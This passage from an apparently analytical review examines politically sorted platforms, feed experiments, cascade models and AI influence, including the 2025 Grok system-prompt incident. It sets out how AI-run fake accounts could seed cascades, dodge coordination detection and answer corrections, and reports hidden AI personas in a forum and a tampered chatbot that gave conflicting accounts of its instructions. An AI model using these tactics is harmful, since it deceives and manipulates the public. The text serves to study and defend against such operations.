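Nyhan and colleagues point out that a three-month experiment cannot undo or reveal the effects of years of earlier exposure, that Facebook is a small part of most people's information, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. They chose not to add any for ethical reasons. Their experiment is good evidence that modestly reducing like-minded content in the feed has little effect during an election season. It is weaker evidence about people who join a platform where nearly everyone agrees with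 them.

Newer experiments have produced some effects, mostly by changing something other than the number of like-minded sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The study followed 1,256 users over ten days in the summer of 2024. For the last seven days, users saw either fewer of these posts, more of them or their normal feed. Feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale among people who saw fewer of the posts and cooled by 2.5 degrees among those who saw more.

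The results probably differ from those on Facebook partly because the treatment was stronger. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of hostile posts from view in the group that saw fewer of them. Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, as a side effect. What an audience reads about its opponents may matter more than how many of its members agree with each other, and hostile posts can appear as easily on a politically mixed platform as on one whose users mostly agree.

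The longest of the new experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to a normal feed or one of five new rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings favoured civil posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, one showed posts that broke party stereotypes, and one added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees and lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 SD. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

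Seven of the eight estimates in the Facebook study were also within 0.03 SD of zero, so the "null" and "positive" results are closer than they sound. Two of the five rankings worked on their own. One demoted insults and outrage as well as favouring civil posts, and the other added news. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* also found benefits from following news accounts, although Stray and colleagues saw no gain in knowledge.

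In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm shifted 0.12 SD toward conservative positions on policy and current events, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party loyalties and feelings toward the two parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no detectable effect.

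Part of the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no effect. It explains the like-minded experiment less well, because Facebook had demoted accounts that participants already followed. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

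This is a case of AI influence because a feed algorithm selects what people see. Divided audiences limited its reach. X users make up 21% of American adults, so if all of them had shifted by 0.12 SD, the national average would have moved by about 0.025 SD, not counting any effect they had on other people.

That last qualification applies to all the feed experiments. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread, notes that a new algorithm also changes how people interact with one another. The experiments altered the feeds of scattered individuals while most of their contacts saw the usual posts. Sorting changes the surroundings of everyone on a platform at once, and no experiment has reproduced that. Results about party politics also may not carry over to other subjects. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* accepts that political echo chambers have limited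 effects on most people but points to a sharp divide in health information during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What an influence operator gains from sorting

Sorting could help someone who runs AI-written accounts in two ways: by revealing an audience's politics and by removing the people who would object.

The evidence for the first is fairly direct. *Okay, which of you are still using Facebook?* reports Pew's finding that 8% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans use Bluesky, while 6% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats use Truth Social. If the parties are about equal in size, a Bluesky user who supports either one has about an 89% chance of being a Democrat, and such a user on Truth Social has about an 86% chance of being a Republican. An operator who knows only the platform will therefore guess these users' party correctly most of the time. The percentages are rounded, so the true probabilities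 could be several points higher or lower.

Political sorting across platforms gives operators only a limited advantage. Knowing that someone uses X, where the parties are closer to balance, reveals much less about their politics, and knowing that they use Facebook or YouTube can hardly reveal more, because so many people use those sites. On these larger platforms, operators can also infer people's politics from their public posts, much as Di Martino and colleagues did from links, and AI makes this easy. Using a politically sorted platform saves operators this step but limits them to a few per cent of adults. Knowing someone's party also helps only if a message tailored to it persuades better than a general one.

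The second advantage is a reasoned inference, not a measured effect. *A Framework for Information Disorder* (Ricard, Yañez and Hora, 2025), a review of 95 articles, lists fragmented sources among the conditions that help falsehoods spread, because journalists lose their role as gatekeepers. Di Martino and colleagues counted links and reactions, and Törnberg counted how often people post. Neither recorded whether false claims meet fewer objections on a sorted platform, or whether more people there come to believe them.

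Törnberg's results suggest that opponents' objections can disappear from a platform even if the opponents stay. Democrats who still read X but no longer post can see a false story there without answering it. An operator on X may therefore reach a mixed audience while the discussion remains one-sided, which could be more useful than a platform full of allies.

Even without opponents to correct falsehoods, a group that mostly shares credible news may reject an invented story that flatters its side, and moderators may remove the accounts behind it. Bluesky and Truth Social are both heavily sorted by politics, yet questionable sources supplied 2.9% of the rated links on Bluesky and 79.8% on Truth Social. Nobody has tested whether Bluesky's users are as careful with stories they would like to be true.

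The Facebook experiment comes closest to testing the fear, and it gives little support to it. Participants saw more from the other side and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, yet they believed false claims about as much as before. But the experiment did not track whether a particular falsehood drew a reply, or what happened to people who saw it without a reply. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same false story on a sorted platform and a mixed one, count the objections, and ask readers what they believed.

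## Cascades in connected and divided networks

No field test has compared how a falsehood fares on sorted and mixed platforms, so researchers have turned to mathematical models and laboratory games, in which they can change who sees whom and keep everything else the same. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses an economic model to show how a crowd of sensible people can settle on a mistake. In the model, people who see one another's choices soon do best to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

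### How a wrong cascade forms

Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a rumour, which is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points the right way with probability *p*, independently of everyone else's. Each also sees all the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

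Let *p* be 0.6 and the rumour be false. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field, follow three people through the model:

- Ann has only her own signal, so she believes the rumour with probability 0.4.
- Bob can work out Ann's signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he chooses as she did. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin.
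- Carol copies Ann and Bob if they agree. When both believe the rumour, she knows that Ann's signal supported it and that Bob's probably did, which outweighs her one signal against it. If they disagree, their choices cancel and she decides on her own signal, as Ann did.

When Carol copies, her choice reveals nothing about her own signal. The fourth person therefore knows only what Carol knew and copies too, and so does everyone afterwards.

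Ann and Bob both believe the rumour with probability 0.28. Either both signals are wrong (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), or only Ann's is wrong and Bob's coin falls her way (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12). They both reject it with probability 0.48 and split with probability 0.24. After a split the next two people face the same odds again, so:

chance of a wrong cascade = 0.28 + (0.24 × 0.28) + (0.24² × 0.28) + … = 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.37

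A cascade nearly always starts early. The chance that none has begun after ten people is 0.24⁵, or less than 0.1%.

The crowd is therefore right about 63% of the time, hardly better than Ann on her own. If 101 people with the same signals voted by secret ballot, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The cascade hides nearly all of the evidence the group has. The 2021 review adds that if people could see each other's signals as well as their choices, they would all eventually choose correctly. A count of likes or shares is more like a list of choices, but people reveal some of their signals when they explain themselves in a discussion.

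The review also cites evidence that people copy mistakes. Professional traders in Chicago followed others' wrong choices instead of their own signals, and patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had done so. Most real cases mix learning from others' choices with other motives, such as rewards for fitting in, so the model's exact percentages don't apply to any real rumour.

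### One society or ten groups

The model can be extended to a fragmented society. The illustrative figures below compare one large population, in which everyone sees all earlier choices, with ten equally large groups that cannot see each other's choices.

| | One connected population | Ten separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone is wrong | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Chance that more than half of people are wrong | 0.37 | 0.12 |
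| Chance that at least one group is wrong | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Average share of people who are wrong | 37% | 37% |
| Fake first movers needed to mislead everyone | 2 | 20 |

The chance that everyone is wrong falls from 0.37 to 0.37¹⁰, because ten groups would have to make the same mistake independently. The chance that no group is wrong is 0.63¹⁰, or about 0.01, so at least one group is almost certainly wrong. Dividing the network leaves the average number of mistaken people unchanged but makes it less likely that everyone is wrong or that everyone is right.

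Whether division in a network is an improvement depends on the kind of harm. It helps with elections and referendums, because their results depend on what most people believe. But a measles outbreak can happen if just one community wrongly decides against the vaccine, and division makes it almost certain that at least one will.

Contact after the groups have made up their minds would also help. If the ten groups compared their conclusions and adopted the majority view, tossing a coin to break a tie, the whole society would be wrong about 20% of the time instead of 37%. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about a single line of people, who may do better if the first choices stay hidden until a number of people have chosen. Separation is most useful while people are forming a view. If it continues afterwards, the groups that were right cannot help the others.

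### Fake first movers

An operator can remove the element of luck by making the first two accounts in a chain fakes that endorse the rumour. The third person is then in Carol's position and copies them, whatever the private evidence. The operator needs two fake accounts to do this in the connected population and 20 in the divided one, two for each group.

Running ten times as many false accounts was hard when people had to write every post and keep every identity consistent, but a language model can do most of that work. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment in which 34 hidden AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments in a live discussion forum over four months. The personas inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and adjusted their replies. The experiment used more accounts than the ten-group example requires, although all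 of them were in one forum.

In the 1992 model, if the first person's evidence is known to be slightly better than everyone else's, the second person copies the first, and so does everyone after. The operator could therefore replace two ordinary accounts with one that passes for a doctor or an engineer.

Suspicion gives people only limited protection. Suppose they allow for the possibility that any earlier account is a fake that endorses the rumour. If their signals are right 60% of the time, two fakes are still enough to start a cascade unless people think that at least about a third of the accounts are fake. Above that level, the operator needs more fakes, but people also learn less from the choices of real users.

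Corrections are a better defence, because cascades are fragile. If Carol's own signal contradicts the rumour, she is only about 53% confident that it is true, and the millionth person to copy is no surer. A public report that is right just 54% of the time would be enough to make people go back to their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the benefit of public reports for 1,000 people with signals that are right 75% of the time. The chance of ending in the correct cascade was 0.81 without public information, 0.86 with one public report on average and 0.98 with ten.

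However, an operator who watches the discussion can respond to a correction. If the correction is weak, about as reliable as one person's signal, a single new fake endorsement is enough to restart the cascade. If it is right 90% of the time, everyone rejects the rumour and ignores the occasional account that still supports it. So a strong correction matters more than a quick, tentative one when the operator's accounts can answer within minutes. In the divided society, the correction also has to reach every group.

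The protection disappears if all the groups depend on the same source. Suppose the first two people in each group ask the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. Both follow it, and the rest of their group follows them. All ten groups are then wrong together with probability 0.4, which is about 8,000 times the figure for independent groups and slightly higher than the figure for the connected population. If somebody has deliberately made the chatbot give a false answer, the probability is 1. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that edits what people write to each other. Such an AI could also be a shared source.

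### When clusters help a story to start

In the cascade model, everyone in a group sees everyone else. In real networks, people see only some of the others, and the effect of these gaps depends on how many contacts it takes to convince someone. In simple contagion, one contact is enough, as with a virus or the news that a shop has closed. In complex contagion, a person needs to hear a claim from several contacts, which is likely when it sounds odd or would be embarrassing to repeat.

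Clusters slow simple contagion because most ties inside a cluster lead to people who have already heard the news, and few lead out. The same repetition can help complex contagion. Someone who hears a strange claim from one distant acquaintance can dismiss it, but a person in a close-knit group may hear it from three friends who also know each other. The group can be convinced before outsiders have heard the claim, and several members can then repeat it to the same outsider.

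Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, simulated this with 100 people who had eight contacts each on average. Twenty of them formed a cluster, which he made more closed by replacing a share of its outside ties with inside ones. A person adopted the story once the share of their contacts who had adopted it passed a threshold. At a threshold of 27%, a person with eight contacts adopts the story after three of them do. Each run started with one member of the cluster and all of that person's contacts as adopters, and counted as a success if more than half the network adopted the story. He ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

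At that threshold, the story spread throughout the network in about 65% of runs without a cluster and more than 85% with the most favourable cluster. The success rate peaked when about 60% of the cluster's outside ties were redirected to its own members. Above 70% it fell quickly, because the story could no longer spread beyond the cluster. In the successful runs, almost all the early adopters belonged to the cluster, and most outsiders adopted the story several steps later.

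Törnberg also made the cluster's members easier to convince, as people are when a story suits their politics. This increased the cluster's effect, up to a point. The most effective cluster was also less isolated, since members who need little persuasion can have more of their ties outside the cluster. He found similar patterns in networks built from politicians' retweets, where stories also spread best from clusters that were only partly closed.

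Part of the benefit may come from how he built the cluster. Replacing an outside tie with an inside one gives the cluster an extra connection, because both ends are now inside. By a rough count, members of the best-performing cluster have about 12 contacts each instead of eight, so the story starts with about 13 people instead of nine.

The starting point matters more. Törnberg assumed that the story begins inside the cluster, and he cites earlier mathematical work in which clusters hinder complex contagion that begins outside. An echo chamber could therefore shelter its members from an outside story and still help a story that starts inside it spread more widely. An operator with AI accounts can choose where to begin, so the results for stories that begin outside have little bearing on a planned campaign.

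Observational evidence points the same way but is weaker than it looks. In *Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media*, Choi, Chun and colleagues (2020) examined 125 rumours in 289,202 tweets and retweets by 176,362 users. Rumours spread by echo-chamber members travelled further and faster than others. But they defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had spread the same rumours. The more people share a rumour, the more likely it is that some of them belong to such a group, so popularity could explain some of the link.

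### Votes and who sees them

Models like these assume how people respond to their neighbours. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, tested a related idea in voting games with 2,520 people recruited online in 2018. Each game had two parties of 12 players. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while they watched a poll of other players' intentions. Players earned 2 units if their own party got more than 60% of the vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did, so they had a reason to give way when their side was losing.

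The researchers changed only whose intentions each player saw. This is enough to favour one party even if both have the same number of members and every player appears in the same number of polls. If 24 players each see six others, the polls have 144 places, 72 for each party. Yellow could fill four of the six places in 18 polls. Those 18 players would see yellow ahead by four to two, and the other six would see only purple. Purple would waste half its places on those six players. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party's votes go to waste.

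A player's influence assortment depends on which parties the people in their poll belong to. If at least half belong to the player's own party, the score is that party's share of the poll. Otherwise, the score is the opposing party's share with a minus sign. A player who sees four allies and two opponents scores +0.67, and one who sees two allies and four opponents scores −0.67. The party with the higher average score has the advantage.

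| Who sees whom | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls for everyone | 48% (neither favoured) | 55% |
| One party favoured by the network | 57% | 45% |
| One party favoured by six bots | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see allies | 51% (neither favoured) | 15% |
| Bots placed equally for both parties | 50% (neither favoured) | 0% |

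The bots in these games were simple programs whose voting intention was always for their own party. Six of them, a quarter of the players, moved the average vote by a few points. The party they supported did not pass 60% significantly more often than its rival, so the bots were more effective at preventing a decision than at securing one for their party.

The fourth row is closest to a politically sorted society. When both parties mostly saw allies, neither gained an advantage, but they reached agreement in only 15% of games, compared with 55% when the polls were balanced. Players had good reason to compromise but could not see that they needed to. The earlier accounting rule measures the average shift in opinion, so it would miss this harm because the votes still divide evenly.

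Stewart and colleagues also simulated larger networks, where gerrymandering sometimes gave a majority to a party half the size of its rival. In real American data, they found that networks of political blogs in 2004 and Twitter mentions in 2010 favoured Republicans, while a network of news reading in 2016 favoured Democrats. These data describe who was exposed to whom and don't show that anyone voted differently. The game also gave players incentives that most people don't have outside it, since they were penalised if the vote was deadlocked after four minutes and could settle for a quarter of the prize by backing the other party.

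Unlike those bots, language-model agents can hold a conversation. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), such agents joined groups of people who were developing shared conventions. The agents changed how strongly the groups agreed, what they agreed on and how far people felt the result was their own. These effects did not grow steadily with the share of agents, so an operator could not count on gaining influence by adding accounts. The agents had no formal role as mediators, and the researchers warn that a consensus shaped by agents may look like any other from the outside.

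### Synthetic consensus

These mechanisms help explain how the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe in their January 2026 *Science* article could create a synthetic consensus. In each community, the swarm's accounts would act as Carol's two predecessors, or as the several friends that complex contagion requires. They could also like one another's posts until a story seemed to have wide support.

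A swarm could test many versions of a message to see which works, and it could avoid detection better than older bots did. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts because their activity is too similar to be coincidental, but a language model can give each account its own vocabulary and posting hours. The swarm doesn't need famous accounts, since Schroeder and colleagues suggest it could work at the edges of a network, where they say new movements often begin.

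Some of this is documented. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which language models wrote falsehoods that readers rated as more human than those written by people, and others in which models changed people's deep-seated beliefs. They also cite deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings) from the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

The swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe is a projection. None of their examples shows accounts that coordinate by themselves, adapt to replies and persuade separate communities that everyone agrees. They expect harm mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and check little about who is behind an account. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, including moves to smaller communities and greater reliance on verified news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*,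 from October 2026, still describes swarms as plausible in the near future, and a mixture of AI output and human cultural knowledge as the more likely threat for now. Known campaigns have already run across several platforms, but that alone does not make them swarms.

The argument also has a gap about fragmentation. People must be able to see other communities to believe that communities which normally disagree have come to agree. In a completely divided society, a swarm could fake agreement within each group, but nobody would see agreement between groups. Synthetic consensus across groups should therefore work best in a partly divided society, where people see something of other groups but seldom know anyone in them well enough to ask. Törnberg's most effective cluster was partly closed for a related reason.

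A partly divided society also makes investigators' work harder, since each may see only the accounts in one community. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would pool evidence from different places. They also recommend simulating swarms with AI agents in artificial networks, because defenders cannot observe how a real swarm makes decisions.

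### Simulated groups that use AI

Other researchers already use similar simulations to study ordinary chatbots, which need not involve any plan to deceive. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played all the characters, in like-minded groups of four similar characters or mixed groups of seven, some of them very different from the rest. Over seven rounds, each character exchanged views with another and, in most versions, also consulted an AI assistant instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral.

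The researchers compared final ratings, on a five-point scale, with those from the same kind of group without an assistant. A neutral assistant that knew nothing about its user changed the average by 0.123 points in like-minded groups and 0.069 in mixed ones. An assistant that disagreed changed it by almost the same amount in both, 0.128 in like-minded groups and 0.123 in mixed ones. Disagreement had a larger effect when the assistant knew the user's profile, changing the average by 0.211 in mixed groups.

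Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded characters push each other toward extremes and that a neutral assistant pulls them back. If so, a divided society would be more open to AI influence, but some of that influence would be moderating. Their measure cannot confirm this because, as they acknowledge, it records the size of each change but not its direction. Random variation also inflates the measure, because rises and falls both count as positive. Averages over four characters vary more than averages over seven, so chance could account for some of the gap between 0.123 and 0.069.

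The larger doubt is whether the characters behave like people. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 AI characters discuss contested topics for ten rounds, and ran the same characters alone for comparison. Even the solo characters, which read only their own earlier replies, lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. Groups ended with less variance than the solo characters in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 of them every character that took a side took the same one. A simulated group can therefore converge partly because of how the model works. Grisold and Schneider's comparison with assistant-free groups reduces this problem, but without solo runs they could not measure how much the models drifted on their own.

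People's opinions seem harder to change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 participants rated their views on topics such as a universal basic income before and after reading three messages from peers. The spread of opinion changed little, and views moved slightly toward the middle on average. Language models given each participant's profile and starting opinion had difficulty reproducing how people revised their views.

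Small choices in a simulation's design can affect its results as much as the social factor being studied. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had AI characters play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Presenting the same character description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and changed it by about one point in another.

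They also simulated an echo chamber of 100 characters with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Connecting like-minded characters somewhat more often at the start raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. That effect is reasonable, because the starting connections represent a real social difference. But doubling the number of posts in each character's feed also raised the share, from 54% to 57%, while changing how much the characters remembered had no significant effect, so researchers would be unlikely to guess in advance which settings matter.

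Ye and colleagues conclude that the checks on a simulation should match the claim it supports. Suggesting a hypothesis needs the least checking, explaining a social mechanism needs more, and recommending a policy needs the most. Grisold and Schneider used models from three companies, and the models' results for individual statements correlated only weakly to moderately (0.30 to 0.38). They mostly present their results as hypotheses for experiments with people, but they also suggest that regulators might require chatbots to be neutral to counter extremism. Their simulation cannot support that proposal without tests on people, particularly since it did not measure which way opinions moved.

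## Grok on X

In the ten-group example, separation stopped protecting people once every group relied on the same chatbot, especially if somebody had tampered with its answers. In a real case, staff at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the answers its chatbot, Grok, gave on political subjects. xAI also owns the social network X, so one company controls both the chatbot and the platform where its answers appear. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and get a public reply.

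### The replies of May 2025

On 12 May 2025, the United States admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had claimed for months that violence against farmers there was a "white genocide", which the South African government denies. On 13 May, according to Gizmodo, he shared a post claiming that each cross at a memorial stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses represent murdered farmers of any race.

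At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to users' messages. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about attacks on white farmers.

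Users noticed that afternoon. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reports that journalists got the same kind of reply from several accounts. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. When CNBC asked Grok on Wednesday whether anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject, it said this appeared to be the case, but on Thursday it denied it. Neither answer is good evidence, because chatbots often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

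xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, whom it did not name, and said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop staff from changing them without review and to have a team monitor the answers around the clock.

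xAI had given a similar explanation before. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls that in February 2025 users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed that on an employee too. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, the company also blamed the May change for later answers in which Grok doubted the death toll of the Holocaust.

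Before xAI commented, outside experts suspected a change to the system prompt. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial reasoned that a more careful change to the model itself would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt but thought badly done extra training could have had the same effect.

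The change affected Grok's topics more than its conclusions. One reply about a baseball player added that, according to official data, the farm murders are part of wider crime, and that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence of genocide. In another reply, quoted in Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025), Grok was "skeptical of both narratives". Even replies that didn't endorse the fringe claim could make it look like one side of a serious debate.

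### Why it ended quickly

The replies lasted only hours, and nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind. The best explanation for their short run is that the change was clumsy. Someone who asks about a baseball player's salary and gets a paragraph about farm murders can tell without any expertise that something is wrong. Platformer predicted that later interventions would be more subtle, relevant and personal, and therefore harder to catch.

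Later changes to Grok partly support this. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect a change.

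In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a new instruction for Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could evidently change Grok's politics quickly but had trouble controlling the direction.

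Some changes were still easy to notice. In the same month, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes on X, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Many of the posts soon disappeared, and Grok temporarily stopped giving text replies.

Outside scrutiny also helped in May. Because Grok's replies were public, users could compare them and see that the problem was not limited to one conversation. In a private chat, each person would have seen only their own odd answer. xAI could delete the replies, but it did not control CNBC, 404 Media or the other outlets that reported on them. Prat's model of media capture predicts this protection. The promise to publish system prompts also made it easier for outsiders to run later tests.

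There is less evidence that confinement to one platform made much difference. Other companies' chatbots were unaffected, and most American adults do not use X. But the replies stopped too soon to show whether the claim would have spread from X on its own. Screenshots and news reports carried it well beyond the people who had asked Grok a question, usually with an explanation that the chatbot had malfunctioned.

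A more careful operator would avoid such an obvious mistake and would face less scrutiny, because reporters would have nothing strange to report.

### Who asks Grok and who sees the answers

Most of Grok's public replies reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 requests and Grok's replies to them from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the incident. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. About 80% of the requests came in the middle of a conversation, where casual readers are less likely to see them. About 38% of the exchanges concerned politics, and 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something.

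In the sample, 76.8% of users asked only once and 1.46% asked five times or more. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because someone who asked several times may appear only once in a sample of replies. The median is also a poor guide to total reach, since a few replies under popular posts could account for most of the views. The sample also covers the feature's first months, when many people may have been trying it out.

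Small audiences can add up when there are enough requests. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts the English-language fact-checks that X users requested from Grok and from Perplexity, another company's bot, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the latest version of that study puts the total at 1,555,275, or about 6,400 a day.

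People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. An early version of the study found that when both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so Republicans who relied on Grok and Democrats who relied on Perplexity would have received opposite verdicts.

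Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's reputation may therefore limit its influence on people who distrust Musk, but not on his supporters.

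Grok's corrections have few competitors on X. The main one is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. This makes it hard for one group to control the notes, but the process is slow.

Wack and Warren compared the two systems using a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day. They then looked at 29,294 of the questioned posts, leaving out deleted posts and replies to other posts.

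| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, for notes that X displayed |
| Coverage of the questioned posts | 30,390 answers recovered | Displayed note on 3.3% of posts |
| Who decides | A model under xAI's instructions | Volunteers who usually disagree |

Wack and Warren recovered a true or false verdict from Grok for about 65% of these posts. Few of those posts carried a displayed note, so Grok was the only one of the two systems to give a public verdict on most of the questioned posts. Its verdict was "true" 51.4% of the time, so it does not simply confirm users' doubts. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source, and another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, so most users had no easy way to check what they were told.

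Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other. The latest version of the study by Renault and colleagues compared Grok with three fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On posts like these, deliberate bias in Grok's answers could be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences of judgement.

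### AI that edits other people's posts

Grok's replies carry its name, but an AI that edits a post before publication can influence readers who think they are reading another person's words. Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

The researchers tested nine language models from five families: Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen. The models either turned an argument into a post or improved an existing post, on 13 contested topics. The researchers instructed them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts whose stance was known. The lean is the edited text's score minus the original's.

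For the main results, the researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their view. The models still changed posts systematically. On feminism, for example, a Gemma model strengthened posts in favour and softened those against.

The five model families mostly leaned in similar directions, possibly because they were trained on much of the same internet text. If so, people who choose between these companies' models may get less variety than they expect. Grok was not among the models tested, so it may not lean the same way.

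Part of the shift may come from cheerful wording rather than politics. The Gemma model moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as a preference for one side. But tone is unlikely to explain all of it, because a model's lean in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed when the researchers added conservative viewpoints to its instructions. Tests with human readers would show whether people notice the changes the classifiers detected.

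Models' stated opinions poorly predict how they will edit posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts against it. A regulator who only questioned a chatbot about politics could therefore miss its effect on users' posts.

### An instruction to challenge the mainstream

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature that xAI controls directly, the "Explain this post" button on X, which makes Grok give background on a post. They ran the instructions that xAI had published for the feature on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok made three claims about each post in each of five runs, for 1,170 claims in all.

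When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, more than half of the claims backed it and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated measurements, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back a post against abortion rights than one for them, though the plausible range was wide, from 9 to 38 points.

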